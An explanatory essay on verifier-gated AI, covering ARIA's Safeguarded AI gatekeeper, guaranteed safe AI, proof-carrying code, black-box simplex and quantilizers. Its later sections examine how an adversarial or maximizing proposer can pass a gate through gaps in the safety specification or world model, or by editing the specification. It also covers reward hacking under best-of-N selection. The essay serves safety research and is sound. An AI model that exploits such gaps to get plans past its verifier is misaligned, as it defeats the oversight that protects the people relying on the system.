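# Verifier-gated action selection in guaranteed-safe AI: does a gatekeeper restrict optimization or redirect it?

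## What is a verifier-gated AI system, and where did the idea come from?

In a verifier-gated AI system, a powerful AI suggests plans, and a plan takes effect only after a separate checking procedure confirms that it meets a stated safety property. The people running the system do not have to trust the AI, but they do have to trust the checker, as well as the description of the world and the definition of safety it uses. The best-known version is the "gatekeeper" of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

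Balancing an electricity grid, which means matching supply to demand from moment to moment, is one of the programme's standard examples. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) puts Britain's balancing costs at £7 billion over 2022/3, so even a small improvement would save a lot of money. Over the next decade, Britain also has to connect millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, too many for traditional central dispatch, according to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project meant to fit ARIA's workflow. Machine learning could coordinate these devices, but the lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting it.

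Suppose an AI suggests a schedule for a power grid for the next hour: which power stations run, how much power each produces, and when the batteries charge. Suppose also that one transmission line is rated for 100 megawatts and the schedule would send 80 megawatts through it. Demand is uncertain, so the checker uses a model of the grid in which the flow on that line can exceed the plan by up to 15 megawatts, which makes the worst case 95. That is within the rating, so the schedule runs if every other line passes the same test. The checker would refuse a schedule that put 90 megawatts on the line, because the worst case would be 105, even though on most days the flow would have stayed within the rating.

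The AI that suggests schedules is the *proposer*. The *gate*, or gatekeeper, sits between the proposer and the switches and lets a proposal take effect only if it has passed verification. The *world model* is a mathematical description of what a proposal would do if carried out; here it consists of the power-flow equations plus the 15-megawatt margin. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, are acceptable, such as "no line exceeds its rating". The *verifier* is the procedure that checks whether a proposal meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the chance that it fails. Often the proposer must also supply a *certificate*, which is evidence checkable by a small trusted program.

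A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a proposal as safe when the proposal is unsafe according to the world model. A sound verifier can still be useless, because one that refuses every proposal meets this definition. It can also approve the 80-megawatt schedule and let the real line overload, if the flow can come out 25 megawatts above plan and the world model doesn't account for that.

### Why checking can cost less than finding

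In the grid example, the verifier only has to do a little arithmetic for each line. Showing that a plan is safe is often much harder, and a verifier working alone would need a long search to do it. With certificates, the proposer does that search instead.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 statement of ARIA's programme, Ammann gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid. A conventional proof that the network keeps the grid stable may be hopeless to write, but an alternative is to find a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity that behaves rather like stored energy. It is zero at the desired steady state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. If such a function exists, the system settles down. Engineers can now train a neural network to serve as the function when nobody can write one by hand. The checker only has to confirm that the function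 has the required properties, regardless of how it was trained. Ammann expects this to take far less effort than finding the function.

The gap between finding and checking is easier to quantify for formal proofs. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the length allowed, while the time to check one grows only in proportion to its length. Their example is a 300-line Python checker for the proof language MetaMath that can handle proofs in ZFC, the standard foundation of mathematics. A good proposer doesn't try every string. If there are 2ⁿ candidates of length n, and a proof of length 2n splits into two halves that the proposer can tackle separately, the search shrinks from 2²ⁿ candidates to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ.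 With n = 20, that is about two million instead of about a trillion. Finding such a split may take great skill, but the checker doesn't need any of it.

This is also why the checker can be trustworthy when the proposer is not. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. A hostile proposer can choose which proof to submit, but it cannot make an invalid step follow the rules. In *Safeguarded AI*, the first version of the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple (2024) therefore wants certificates that can be checked by an algorithm simple enough for people to understand and formally verify by hand. Black-box AI can then do the searching. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise allow AI to write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker".

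Humans don't have to follow the proof either, so long as they understand the program that checks it. They can't as easily delegate the judgement that the proof concerns the right statement. A schedule can be proved to keep every power line within its rating and still fail to supply a hospital. As AI takes over more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit.

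### From proof-carrying code to guaranteed safe AI

The arrangement is older than the worry about powerful AI. In the 1990s, the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee wanted to let an operating system safely run programs from strangers inside its own protected memory. One usual precaution, checking every operation as the program ran, made it slow. Another, a cryptographic signature, shows who wrote a program but not whether the author made a mistake.

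*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out an alternative in which the untrusted producer of a program does the hard part, which is proving the program safe. The host that will run the program publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends the code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The host then uses the code it received to compute a logical formula that, if true, guarantees safety, and checks that the proof proves that formula. Because the host computes the formula itself, the producer cannot substitute a valid proof of something easier. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe.

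Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants to see. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was needed only once, and the filters then ran faster than those made with the existing safe methods. The main practical difficulty was generating the proofs. Necula thought it unlikely that the case-study method would scale to programs of realistic size, and looked to compilers that would produce proofs as they translated code. Checking proofs in the general logical framework that Necula started from could take exponential time in the worst case, so the experiments used a restricted fragment of it to keep checking fast.

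This case was easy by later standards because the safety policy covered matters engineers can state exactly, such as which memory addresses a program may read, and the "world" was a processor, whose instructions are precisely defined. The policy and the world are both harder to specify for a power grid, and harder still for a plan to contain an epidemic.

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, extended the idea to the wider world in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft that was online by December 2022. He later launched the ARIA programme. The draft separates three jobs: learning a world model and finding out what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time. Humans are supposed to understand the world model fully, in the way they understand existing science. They don't need to understand the policy that the planner finds, because a verified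 program checks it.

Dalrymple's draft accounts for uncertainty by using a set of probability distributions as the world model, and the guarantee requires a policy to do well enough under all of them. AI may help even inside the checker, as long as it can affect only how much computation the check takes. In a branch-and-bound algorithm, for example, the program divides the possible situations into regions and computes a guaranteed bound for each. An AI can advise on which region to divide next, because bad advice would slow the program down without making the bounds incorrect.

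Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, published the open agency model in 2023. It divides work among AI systems with different roles. Some generate many different plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in steps, with budgets and monitoring. Most plans are rejected, but the model doesn't require proofs, so it is a looser filter than a verifier. Drexler argued that people can split up planning, judging and acting without making any of the systems less capable: "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The same applies to gates, so the proposer behind one may be as powerful as its builders can make it.

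In September 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro extended the idea of proof-carrying code to physical devices. They imagined graphics processors that would not run uncertified programs and DNA synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety, with secure hardware checking compliance before each action. They also made the strongest claim in this literature, that proof is the only path to controllable AI of human level and beyond. Roughly, they argue that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may well find it.

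I read this as an argument about formal systems. It shows that a fully described machine may have a hidden flaw if one of its properties is unproved, but not that anyone can describe a laboratory or a society well enough for a proof about the description to apply to the real thing. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding the errors of such descriptions as an open challenge.

The following year, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), written by seventeen researchers including Tegmark and Omohundro, grouped these lines of work under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It defined a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification. Where feasible, it should also *overapproximate*, meaning it should allow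 for everything the real system can do and usually for more. The 15-megawatt margin on the line was a small attempt to overapproximate.

The definition is broader than "provably safe". The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always meets its specification, relative to the model. A sound upper limit on the probability of failure also counts. If neither is available, an estimate of that limit counts too, provided it converges on the right answer as computing power grows. The broader definition applies to more real problems, but such an estimate may still be wrong when someone relies on it.

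### How a gate differs from a box

Verifier gating resembles an older proposal called "boxing", in which people confine a powerful AI so that it can do little harm. A typical boxed AI has no internet connection and can only answer questions. A gated AI doesn't act on the world directly either, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. But they say that boxing proposals mostly limit the kinds of channel through which an AI can affect the world, whereas their gate formally verifies the AI's outputs.

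In the grid example, a box might let the AI print text but not touch the switches. Any text could then get through, including a ruinous schedule with a persuasive explanation, and a human operator would have to spot the problem. A gate can let the AI's schedules operate the switches, because each schedule must first pass the verifier. A gate can therefore allow much more powerful outputs than a box does, but it depends more on the specification and the model. It also needs some boxing, because verification achieves nothing if the proposer can act without going through the verifier. The 2024 framework leaves the choice of containment methods to the builder.

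### Maximizing, satisficing and mild optimization

A gate determines whether a plan may run, but not how the proposer chooses that plan. Some older terms describe ways of choosing. A *maximizer* picks the option that scores highest on its objective. A *satisficer* accepts any option that scores above some threshold. *Mild optimization* means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the extreme option.

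The last two are easy to confuse. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, separates them with the example of an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. The AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Even with this seemingly modest goal, it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success beats one with a 0.999 chance, so a maximizer keeps going and may paint a great many cars to raise its chance of success. If any plan with at least a 0.95 chance is acceptable instead, the AI may stop early, but it doesn't have to. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance is also acceptable, however extreme the means.

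A safety specification is a bar of this sort. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able, at least in principle, to satisfy it completely, and their stated reason is to relieve optimisation pressure. Once a schedule keeps every line within its rating, the proposer gains nothing by making it safer. This helps only with safety, and the proposer normally has another objective, such as lowering the cost of electricity. Write U(p) for how well plan p does on that objective, and A for the set of plans that the verifier accepts. If the proposer is a maximizer, the gate narrows its search for the highest U from all plans to those in A, but the proposer may search as hard as before.

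A gate limits which plans run, but it may only redirect the proposer's search without limiting how hard the proposer searches. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 draft raised this problem early, writing that whatever can find a suitable policy is also "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". The commenter hoped for a toy example in which the only policies that satisfy the theorem are ones that optimize more mildly, and understood Dalrymple to agree that this should be possible. If so, a well-made gate would restrain the search as well as the plans. Otherwise, the proposer still picks the most extreme plan that passes, and that plan may pass because of something the specification or the world model left out.

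## How does a proposed plan get approved and carried out?

If a maximizing proposer picks the most extreme plan that passes, the outcome depends heavily on how plans are approved. In version 1.1 of Dalrymple's ARIA thesis, people and AI systems write the world model and the safety specification, and people audit both. The proposer then produces a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a certificate. A checker accepts the pair or returns a counterexample. An accepted policy runs for a limited time under monitoring, and a backup controller takes over when verification fails.

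ARIA hasn't built this whole pipeline. The programme has moved the £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning models into software tools because, according to Ammann, frontier AI has advanced faster than expected. The 2026 thesis still relies on the same main parts, and most other proposals for a gate are variations on them.

### Writing and auditing the model

Developers fine-tune several copies of a pretrained frontier model, each for a different job. One copy discusses risks and benefits with the people affected and drafts numerical safety requirements. Another works with scientists on equations. Others extract parameters from papers, spreadsheets and engineering drawings, or fit models to measurements. Each copy proposes small changes, called "patches", to a shared library of models and specifications. People review every patch, much as programmers review each other's code.

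In Dalrymple's diagram, the AI systems that do this writing stay at roughly human level, while those that search for policies and proofs may be strongly superhuman. If the proposer could edit the definition of safety, the easiest way to pass the test might be to change it, and human reviewers would have to notice. They have a better chance of catching a bad edit from a system about as capable as they are. But both kinds of system descend from the same pretrained model, so they may share some of its faults.

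Under the thesis, teams of people would audit the world models, because every later guarantee rests on them, but it is less clear how complete the audit would be. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0 to level 5, and a later text of version 1.1 sets a target of levels 2 to 4. At level 3, experts in the field have fully audited the model. At level 4, someone has proved that it is a sound simplification of physical law. Level 2 requires only a machine-learned model that people can test by checking whether it gives enough weight to particular human-written models. That test could expose a model that ignores known physics, but it covers only the human-written models chosen for it.

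AI could also help the auditors by looking for situations in which two candidate specifications disagree, so that people can judge a concrete case instead of logical formulas. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the framework, also suggests using narrow AI systems to find surprising consequences of a specification. But it argues against fully automating the modelling, because any mistake or misalignment in the modelling AI could then end up in the guarantee.

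### What the checker has to establish

An appendix to the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues defines the parts formally. S is the set of possible world states, A is the set of actions the AI can take, and O is the set of observations it can receive.

- A policy π chooses an action given the past observations and actions.
- A world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
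- A safety specification ψ assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model.
- A verifier V computes or estimates that number, and returns a set of values in which it may lie.

The system is guaranteed safe if V(π, m) falls within some permissible set, which the people responsible have to choose.

The world model returns a set of probability distributions, as in Dalrymple's 2022 draft, because some uncertainty can't be expressed as a single probability. For a fair coin, one distribution is enough. If we know only that the chance of heads is between 40% and 60%, the set contains a distribution for every value in that range. Using a set also lets a model include people without predicting their behavior. A model of traffic can list everything another driver might do. The verifier then has to check the plan against each possibility, so a longer list rules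 out more plans.

The verifier's answer can also be imprecise. Suppose ψ is the lowest probability, across the whole set, that a power schedule keeps every line within its rating, and the operators require ψ to be at least 0.9999. The schedule passes if the verifier places ψ between 0.99995 and 1, but fails if the verifier can only place it between 0.999 and 1, even though the true value might be 1.

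Dalrymple's thesis gives an example of a specification for a physical system. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

P( some person v: Harmed(v, AIController, ω) and not Harmed(v, DoNothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

Here ω stands for everything uncertain, such as the weather, demand and equipment faults. For each ω, the formula compares two runs of the world model, one with the AI in control and one in which the AI does nothing. An ω counts against the AI if anyone harmed in the first run is unharmed in the second. The probability of drawing such an ω must be below 1 in 10,000.

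The two runs share the same ω so that the controller isn't blamed for harm that would have happened anyway. If a storm would cut off a hospital whether or not the AI acted, the harm appears in both runs and doesn't count. The comparison is also person by person, so a controller can't offset one injury by preventing ten others. However, an ω in which the AI injures a thousand people counts the same as one in which it injures a single person, because the formula depends only on whether there is at least one victim.

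Someone still has to define "Harmed" in the modelling language. The later text uses the example "Injured", which is narrower and probably easier to measure. Doing nothing can be a poor baseline for comparison where people already depend on the AI, but Ammann keeps it in the 2026 thesis.

### A certificate for a grid controller

Suppose x is the number of megawatts by which the flow between two regions departs from its schedule. Each minute it changes according to

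x′ = 0.9x + u + w

where x′ is the next value, u is the controller's adjustment, and w is a disturbance caused by changing demand. If nothing else happens, a tenth of any departure dies away each minute. The world model allows any w from −1 to 1 and attaches no odds to the values in between. The specification requires x to stay between −20 and 20. The controller is a neural network whose job is to buy power where it is cheap, so it will sometimes push the flow further off schedule.

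Engineers could test the network from thousands of starting points and still miss one from which it fails. A *barrier argument* covers every starting state without following individual paths. The proposer finds a boundary with every starting state inside and every unsafe state outside, then shows that no single step can cross it, so no sequence of steps can either. The certificate is a function B that is zero or negative inside the boundary and positive outside. In this example, B(x) = |x| − 20 works.

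Suppose the network's output is limited to |u| ≤ 1. From anywhere inside the boundary, the largest possible departure a minute later is 0.9 × 20 + 1 + 1 = 20. The flow can reach the edge of the safe range but never leave it, so the checker certifies the controller. This check takes one line of arithmetic and doesn't use the network's weights.

With a limit of |u| ≤ 1.5, the sum is 18 + 1.5 + 1 = 20.5. The checker rejects this controller and returns the counterexample x = 20, u = 1.5, w = 1.

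The rejected controller might be harmless. If it always pushes the flow back towards its schedule, then the worst case from x = 20 is a push close to zero, which leaves a departure of at most 18 + 1 = 19. The certificate used only the size of the adjustments, so the checker could not distinguish this controller from one that pushes the flow further off schedule. The proposer can lower the limit to 1 and try again, or prove something more detailed about the network, such as that it never pushes outward by more than 1 once the departure exceeds 19.4 megawatts. The second option restricts the controller less but requires a harder proof. Developers can also feed the counterexample back into training.

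More generally, Dalrymple's thesis concerns claims of the form "if A is true at one time, the probability of B at a later time lies within this range". In the grid example, A is "the flow is within 20 megawatts of schedule now", B is the same statement a minute later, and the probability is exactly 1.

A barrier for a national grid would involve thousands of variables, and other systems need other kinds of certificate. When disturbances are random, a proposer can use a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average, to put an upper bound on the chance of reaching an unsafe state before the goal. A contraction metric shows that neighbouring paths get closer over time. The thesis proposes a single language that covers as many of these as possible, so that the proposer can use whichever sound argument it finds.

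### How strong the guarantee is

Often nobody can find a proof like the one for the small grid controller. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials to "white-box fuzzing", in which a tool examines the system's internal states and generates inputs meant to make it fail. These tests can find faults, but they give no upper limit on how many remain. The higher levels do more, and this table shows what a reported 1% chance of failure means at those levels.

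| Level | What the verifier does | What the reported 1% means |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Samples situations with a method that would eventually cover all of them | An estimate that would become correct if the program ran forever |
| 7 | Does the same, but looks first where failures seem most likely | The same kind of estimate, with a better chance of finding bad cases early |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much a finite run may have missed | An estimate with a known margin of error |
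| 9 | Establishes a sound upper bound | The true chance is at most 1%, relative to the world model |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read | The same bound, which people can check for themselves |

The biggest practical difference is between levels 7 and 8. Suppose a grid fails only when two particular lines trip on the same cold evening. A level 6 or 7 verifier would eventually find this combination, but it might run for weeks before then, with an estimate that looks reassuring. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges the problem and says such estimates at least become more trustworthy as computation increases.

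In their 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. The later ARIA text, which has the same lead author, accepts level 7 if the method includes an adversarial search for bad cases, because it is uncertain whether AI can find sound proofs for systems this complicated. ARIA's gate could therefore approve a policy on evidence that Dalrymple and colleagues considered too weak for a strong guarantee. I think this is the most important change between the two ARIA texts, because the gate was originally attractive for not requiring anyone to trust the proposer's evidence.

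The later text does propose a safeguard for estimates. The certificate is a record of the random sampling, and the checker confirms that the record is valid and that its random numbers match a public source. Presumably this is to stop a proposer from repeating the sampling until one run happens to miss the failures.

### Checking a policy once or checking every action

The checker examines a policy's grid certificate before the policy is deployed. Once the checker has accepted the certificate, the policy can act in any state inside the boundary without further checks. This is *static verification*. The alternative, *run-time verification*, checks each action just before it takes effect.

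Run-time checks can be far less restrictive than static verification. If the flow is 10 megawatts off schedule, an adjustment of 1.5 leads to a departure of at most 9 + 1.5 + 1 = 11.5, well within the limit. Even an adjustment of 10 would pass. The check becomes strict only near the limit, and at x = 20 it allows an outward push of no more than 1. The controller that failed static verification could therefore run almost all the time, and the gate would intervene only when the flow was more than about 19.4 megawatts off schedule.

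This approach suits systems with too many possible states to check in advance, because the verifier only has to consider what can follow from the current state. According to the later ARIA text, static verification of every case may take exponential computation. But a run-time verifier has to finish before the action is due, and the system needs a fallback action in case the verifier rejects the proposed one. Developers can use the same check during training so that the policy never tries a forbidden action.

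Looking one step ahead works for the grid only because the flow tends to settle by itself. From anywhere in the safe range, the departure will be at most 18 + 1 = 19 even if the controller makes no adjustment. By contrast, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 35 metres from a wall, it won't hit the wall in the next tenth of a second, but it can no longer avoid the crash. A useful check therefore has to establish that the system will still be able to stay safe after the next action.

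### The black-box simplex architecture

Engineers have long handled this problem with the simplex architecture. An unverified advanced controller runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simpler backup controller when the system nears an unsafe state. The older version of this architecture requires an advance proof that the backup is safe, which is difficult when the system follows nonlinear equations.

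Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) Neither controller needs verification in their design, and each step goes like this:

1. The advanced controller suggests a command.
2. The backup controller builds a sequence that begins with this command and continues with an escape plan.
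3. The decision module checks whether the sequence would keep the system safe forever, whatever disturbances the world model allows, if its last command repeated indefinitely.
4. If so, the module stores the new sequence. If not, or if it runs out of time, it keeps the old one.
5. The system carries out the next command from the stored sequence.

For the grid, a sequence might be "adjust by 1.5 now, then make no more adjustments". The advanced controller's adjustment takes effect for one minute, because the module has already confirmed that doing nothing afterwards will keep the flow in range.

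The proof of safety is by induction. Someone has to supply a safe command sequence at the start. After that, each step either replaces the stored sequence with another that the decision module has found safe, or uses the next command from the stored one. If a later suggestion passes the module's check, the advanced controller gets control back. The system therefore always has a safe sequence to follow, even if the advanced controller is adversarial and the backup controller is broken, provided that the decision module and the world model are correct.

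A module that refused every new sequence would be safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second theorem. It shows that the advanced controller's commands always take effect if three conditions hold: the advanced controller only suggests commands from which the system can recover, the backup controller finds an escape plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. Real components won't always meet these conditions, so a real module will sometimes refuse a safe command.

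Dalrymple's thesis uses this architecture as its example of run-time verification, but its verifier only has to establish that the backup is "very likely" to be able to recover. This weaker test would be practical for more systems, but a small chance of failure at each action adds up over many actions. The original theorem doesn't have this problem because it covers every disturbance in the model.

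Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture on simulated F-16 aircraft flying straight across a circle towards one another. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft and adapted for larger groups. On its own, the backup let two of three aircraft come within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With the architecture and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, though two of them came within 1,500.5 feet of each other.

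In a test with four aircraft, the collision-avoidance system alone kept them safely apart, by at least 5,342 feet. Adding the architecture cut the smallest separation to 1,600 feet. Mehmood and colleagues count this as a success because the aircraft stayed closer to the advanced controller's intended routes. The result also gives an early indication of how a gate affects a controller with its own goal. Flying near the limit wasn't the advanced controller's goal, but the aircraft ended up there because the gate intervened only when it had to.

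A margin of half a foot is only as reliable as the simulation behind it. For the aircraft, the decision module simulated a single predicted path, not everything that might happen under disturbances. The researchers accounted for disturbances in a test with seven simulated robots, and the calculation took about 2 milliseconds. But the robots moved according to simple linear equations, and the same calculation is much harder for large nonlinear systems.

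### Running for a limited time

In ARIA's design, people still decide whether to deploy a certified policy, informed by the guarantee and by deliberation among those affected. Dalrymple's thesis adds, as a stretch goal, software that translates the verified network into a program with high assurance that the program matches the network. This assurance matters because the proof is about a mathematical function, and a faulty translation could cause the machine to do something else.

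The approval may also expire. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period makes the proof easier and leaves less time for the world model to go wrong. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, then a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a minute and ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 94% for an hour and 24% for a day.

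One-hour approvals reduce risk when each renewal is used to measure the real state again, correct the model, and refuse another hour if something looks wrong. If nobody learned anything between renewals, twenty-four one-hour approvals in a row would carry the same risk as a single approval for a day.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the framework, objects that guarantees may be possible only over short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that short guarantees can be enough. Its example is black-box simplex, where the verifier needs to check only a couple of steps ahead to see whether the advanced controller will leave the region from which the backup can recover. I think the reply is right about the advanced controller, but it leaves out the need to know that the backup can keep the system safe from then on, which in the design by Mehmood and colleagues means forever.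 Such a long guarantee is fairly easy to get for a drone, which can land, or a car, which can pull over, but much harder for a system with no safe place to stop.

While the policy runs, a monitor checks incoming data against the world model, especially the assumptions used in the proof. In the grid example, it can calculate the disturbance after every step as w = x′ − 0.9x − u. If w is outside the range from −1 to 1, the certificate no longer applies and the backup controller should take over.

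The backup helps only if it works in conditions that the main policy's model didn't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which can't just switch off its controller on a motorway. The main system has to meet a full set of driving rules in the situations its designers have modelled. The backup has to meet only a smaller set of core safety rules, but its world model relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. There may be several backups, one behind another. Ammann wants engineers to certify the main controller, monitor and backup together, because the handover between them could fail even if each works correctly alone.

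Some plans have no backup of this kind. A controller can reverse a bad power-flow adjustment within minutes, but no one can take back a drug that patients have already taken. When a plan can't be reversed, the verifier has to assess it correctly before the first step.

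## What does a gate do to the search behind it?

When a plan can't be reversed, safety depends on whether the verifier is right about that plan. A verifier that is right about almost every plan could still be wrong about the one it receives, because most proposers don't choose plans at random. A gate that is very safe with one proposer may therefore be nearly useless with another.

Suppose a proposer could generate any of a million plans for running a power grid, and 50,000 of them are harmful. The gate accepts 100,000 plans, of which 10 are harmful. These false acceptances may occur because the safety specification doesn't mention the harm or because the world model doesn't predict it. The gate still stops 99.98% of the harmful plans, which makes it a good gate by most standards.

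### A proposer that picks at random

If the proposer keeps picking plans at random until one passes, the chance that the accepted plan is harmful is

P(harmful | accepted) = P(harmful and accepted) / P(accepted)

In the example, this is 10 divided by 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. Without the gate it would be 1 in 20, so the gate makes this proposer 500 times safer.

Because the formula divides by the share of plans that pass, a stricter gate isn't always safer. Suppose engineers tighten the limits on the power lines until only 1,000 plans pass. If the 10 harmful plans cause harm in some other way, such as by leaving a hospital without power, they may all still pass, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The gate accepts no more harmful plans than before, but it now rejects most of the harmless plans the proposer would otherwise have picked.

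A gate that accepts a tenth of all plans can make a plan at most ten times as likely to run as it was without the gate. Even a worthless verifier could therefore raise the risk of running a harmful plan from 5% to at most 50%, and it would reach 50% only if all 50,000 harmful plans passed.

Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per plan adds up over many plans. An operator who runs a new random plan every hour has a 63% chance of running at least one harmful plan within about 14 months.

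### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same kind of limit to design the *quantilizer*, a milder alternative to a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth.

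Taylor proved that the expected cost of using a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of picking from the base distribution. That means at most 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the argument. If the base distribution picks action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer picks it with probability Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, because it keeps only a fraction q of the distribution and scales that part up. For any hidden costs c(a) that are never negative,

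Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The limit applies even to harms that no one has thought of, provided the base distribution rarely causes them. Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that keep harm low in this sense.

The guarantee can fail if actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. Suppose half of the base actions have a hidden benefit of £1 million and the other half a hidden cost of £1 million. These cancel out on average, so the base distribution looks harmless, but the half with the higher visible scores could be the costly half. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

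Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a robot was meant to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. A system that maximized the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks. Compared with imitation of human demonstrations, they did clearly better on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two.

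A random proposer behind a gate resembles a quantilizer, except that the gate keeps the plans that pass verification instead of those with the highest utility. With a good verifier, the risk is far below the quantilizer's 1/q limit. But that limit assumes a fairly safe base distribution, and one of the main reasons to build a gate is to use plans that no person would think of. According to Carey, a strategy that sometimes takes actions outside the base distribution has no limit on its losses. For such plans, all protection must come from the verifier, the world model and the specification.

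### A maximizer behind the gate

A maximizer with enough computing power would score all 100,000 accepted plans and submit the best, which might be the cheapest. In that case, the risk depends on whether the cheapest accepted plan is harmful. If the 10 harmful plans are the cheapest, the maximizer will certainly submit one of them. Engineers could cut false acceptances from 10 to 1 without reducing the risk if the remaining harmful plan is the cheapest one accepted.

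In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor explains why maximizers are sensitive to rare errors. An estimate of value can be accurate on average across a base distribution and still be very wrong about an unusual action. Suppose an estimate is £1 too high on average over a million equally likely plans. All the error could be in one plan, which the estimate overvalues by £1 million. A random choice would almost never pick that plan, but a maximizer probably would, because the error puts it at the top of the ranking.

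A gated maximizer can cause harm even if its estimates are perfect. The proposer may calculate the cost of the cheapest grid plan correctly, but the plan can still cause harm that neither the cost calculation nor the safety specification covers.

### Keeping the best of several plans

Real searches usually fall somewhere between a single random pick and a complete ranking. A simple version, known as best-of-N, draws k accepted plans at random and submits the one with the best score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe it as one of the most widely used ways to improve a language model's answers while it runs.

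If the harmful plans score above all the others, one will be selected whenever the k draws include at least one, which has probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᵏ. The table also shows what happens if the harmful plans score differently.

| How the 10 harmful plans score | 1 draw | 100 draws | 10,000 draws | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above all the harmless plans | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| At random places in the top 1% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 1% | 1% |
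| No relation between score and harm | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Below all the harmless plans | 0.01% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |

The gate is the same throughout the table. A stronger search makes its false acceptances more dangerous if the harmful plans score well, and less dangerous if they score badly. If score is unrelated to harm, a full search is as safe as a random draw. But even a moderate relationship can raise the risk, since a full search is 100 times as risky as a random draw when the harmful plans are scattered through the top 1% of scores.

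The risk also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the scores. A plan can't win unless the proposer draws it, so k draws can raise any plan's chance of running by at most a factor of k. A quantilizer with q = 1/k has this same guarantee. The risk is therefore at most 1% for 100 draws, but for 10,000 draws the limit is 100%, which is uninformative.

Those extra draws may also bring little benefit. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of N draws is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this standard result to best-of-N. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises the limit from 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations. In the worst case, the same increase raises the risk of harm from 1% to 63%.

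Research on language models has found similar patterns when the score is unreliable. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N with an imperfect scorer gets worse once N passes some threshold. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Operators of a gated grid might get no warning that they had passed the threshold, because the plans would keep getting cheaper.

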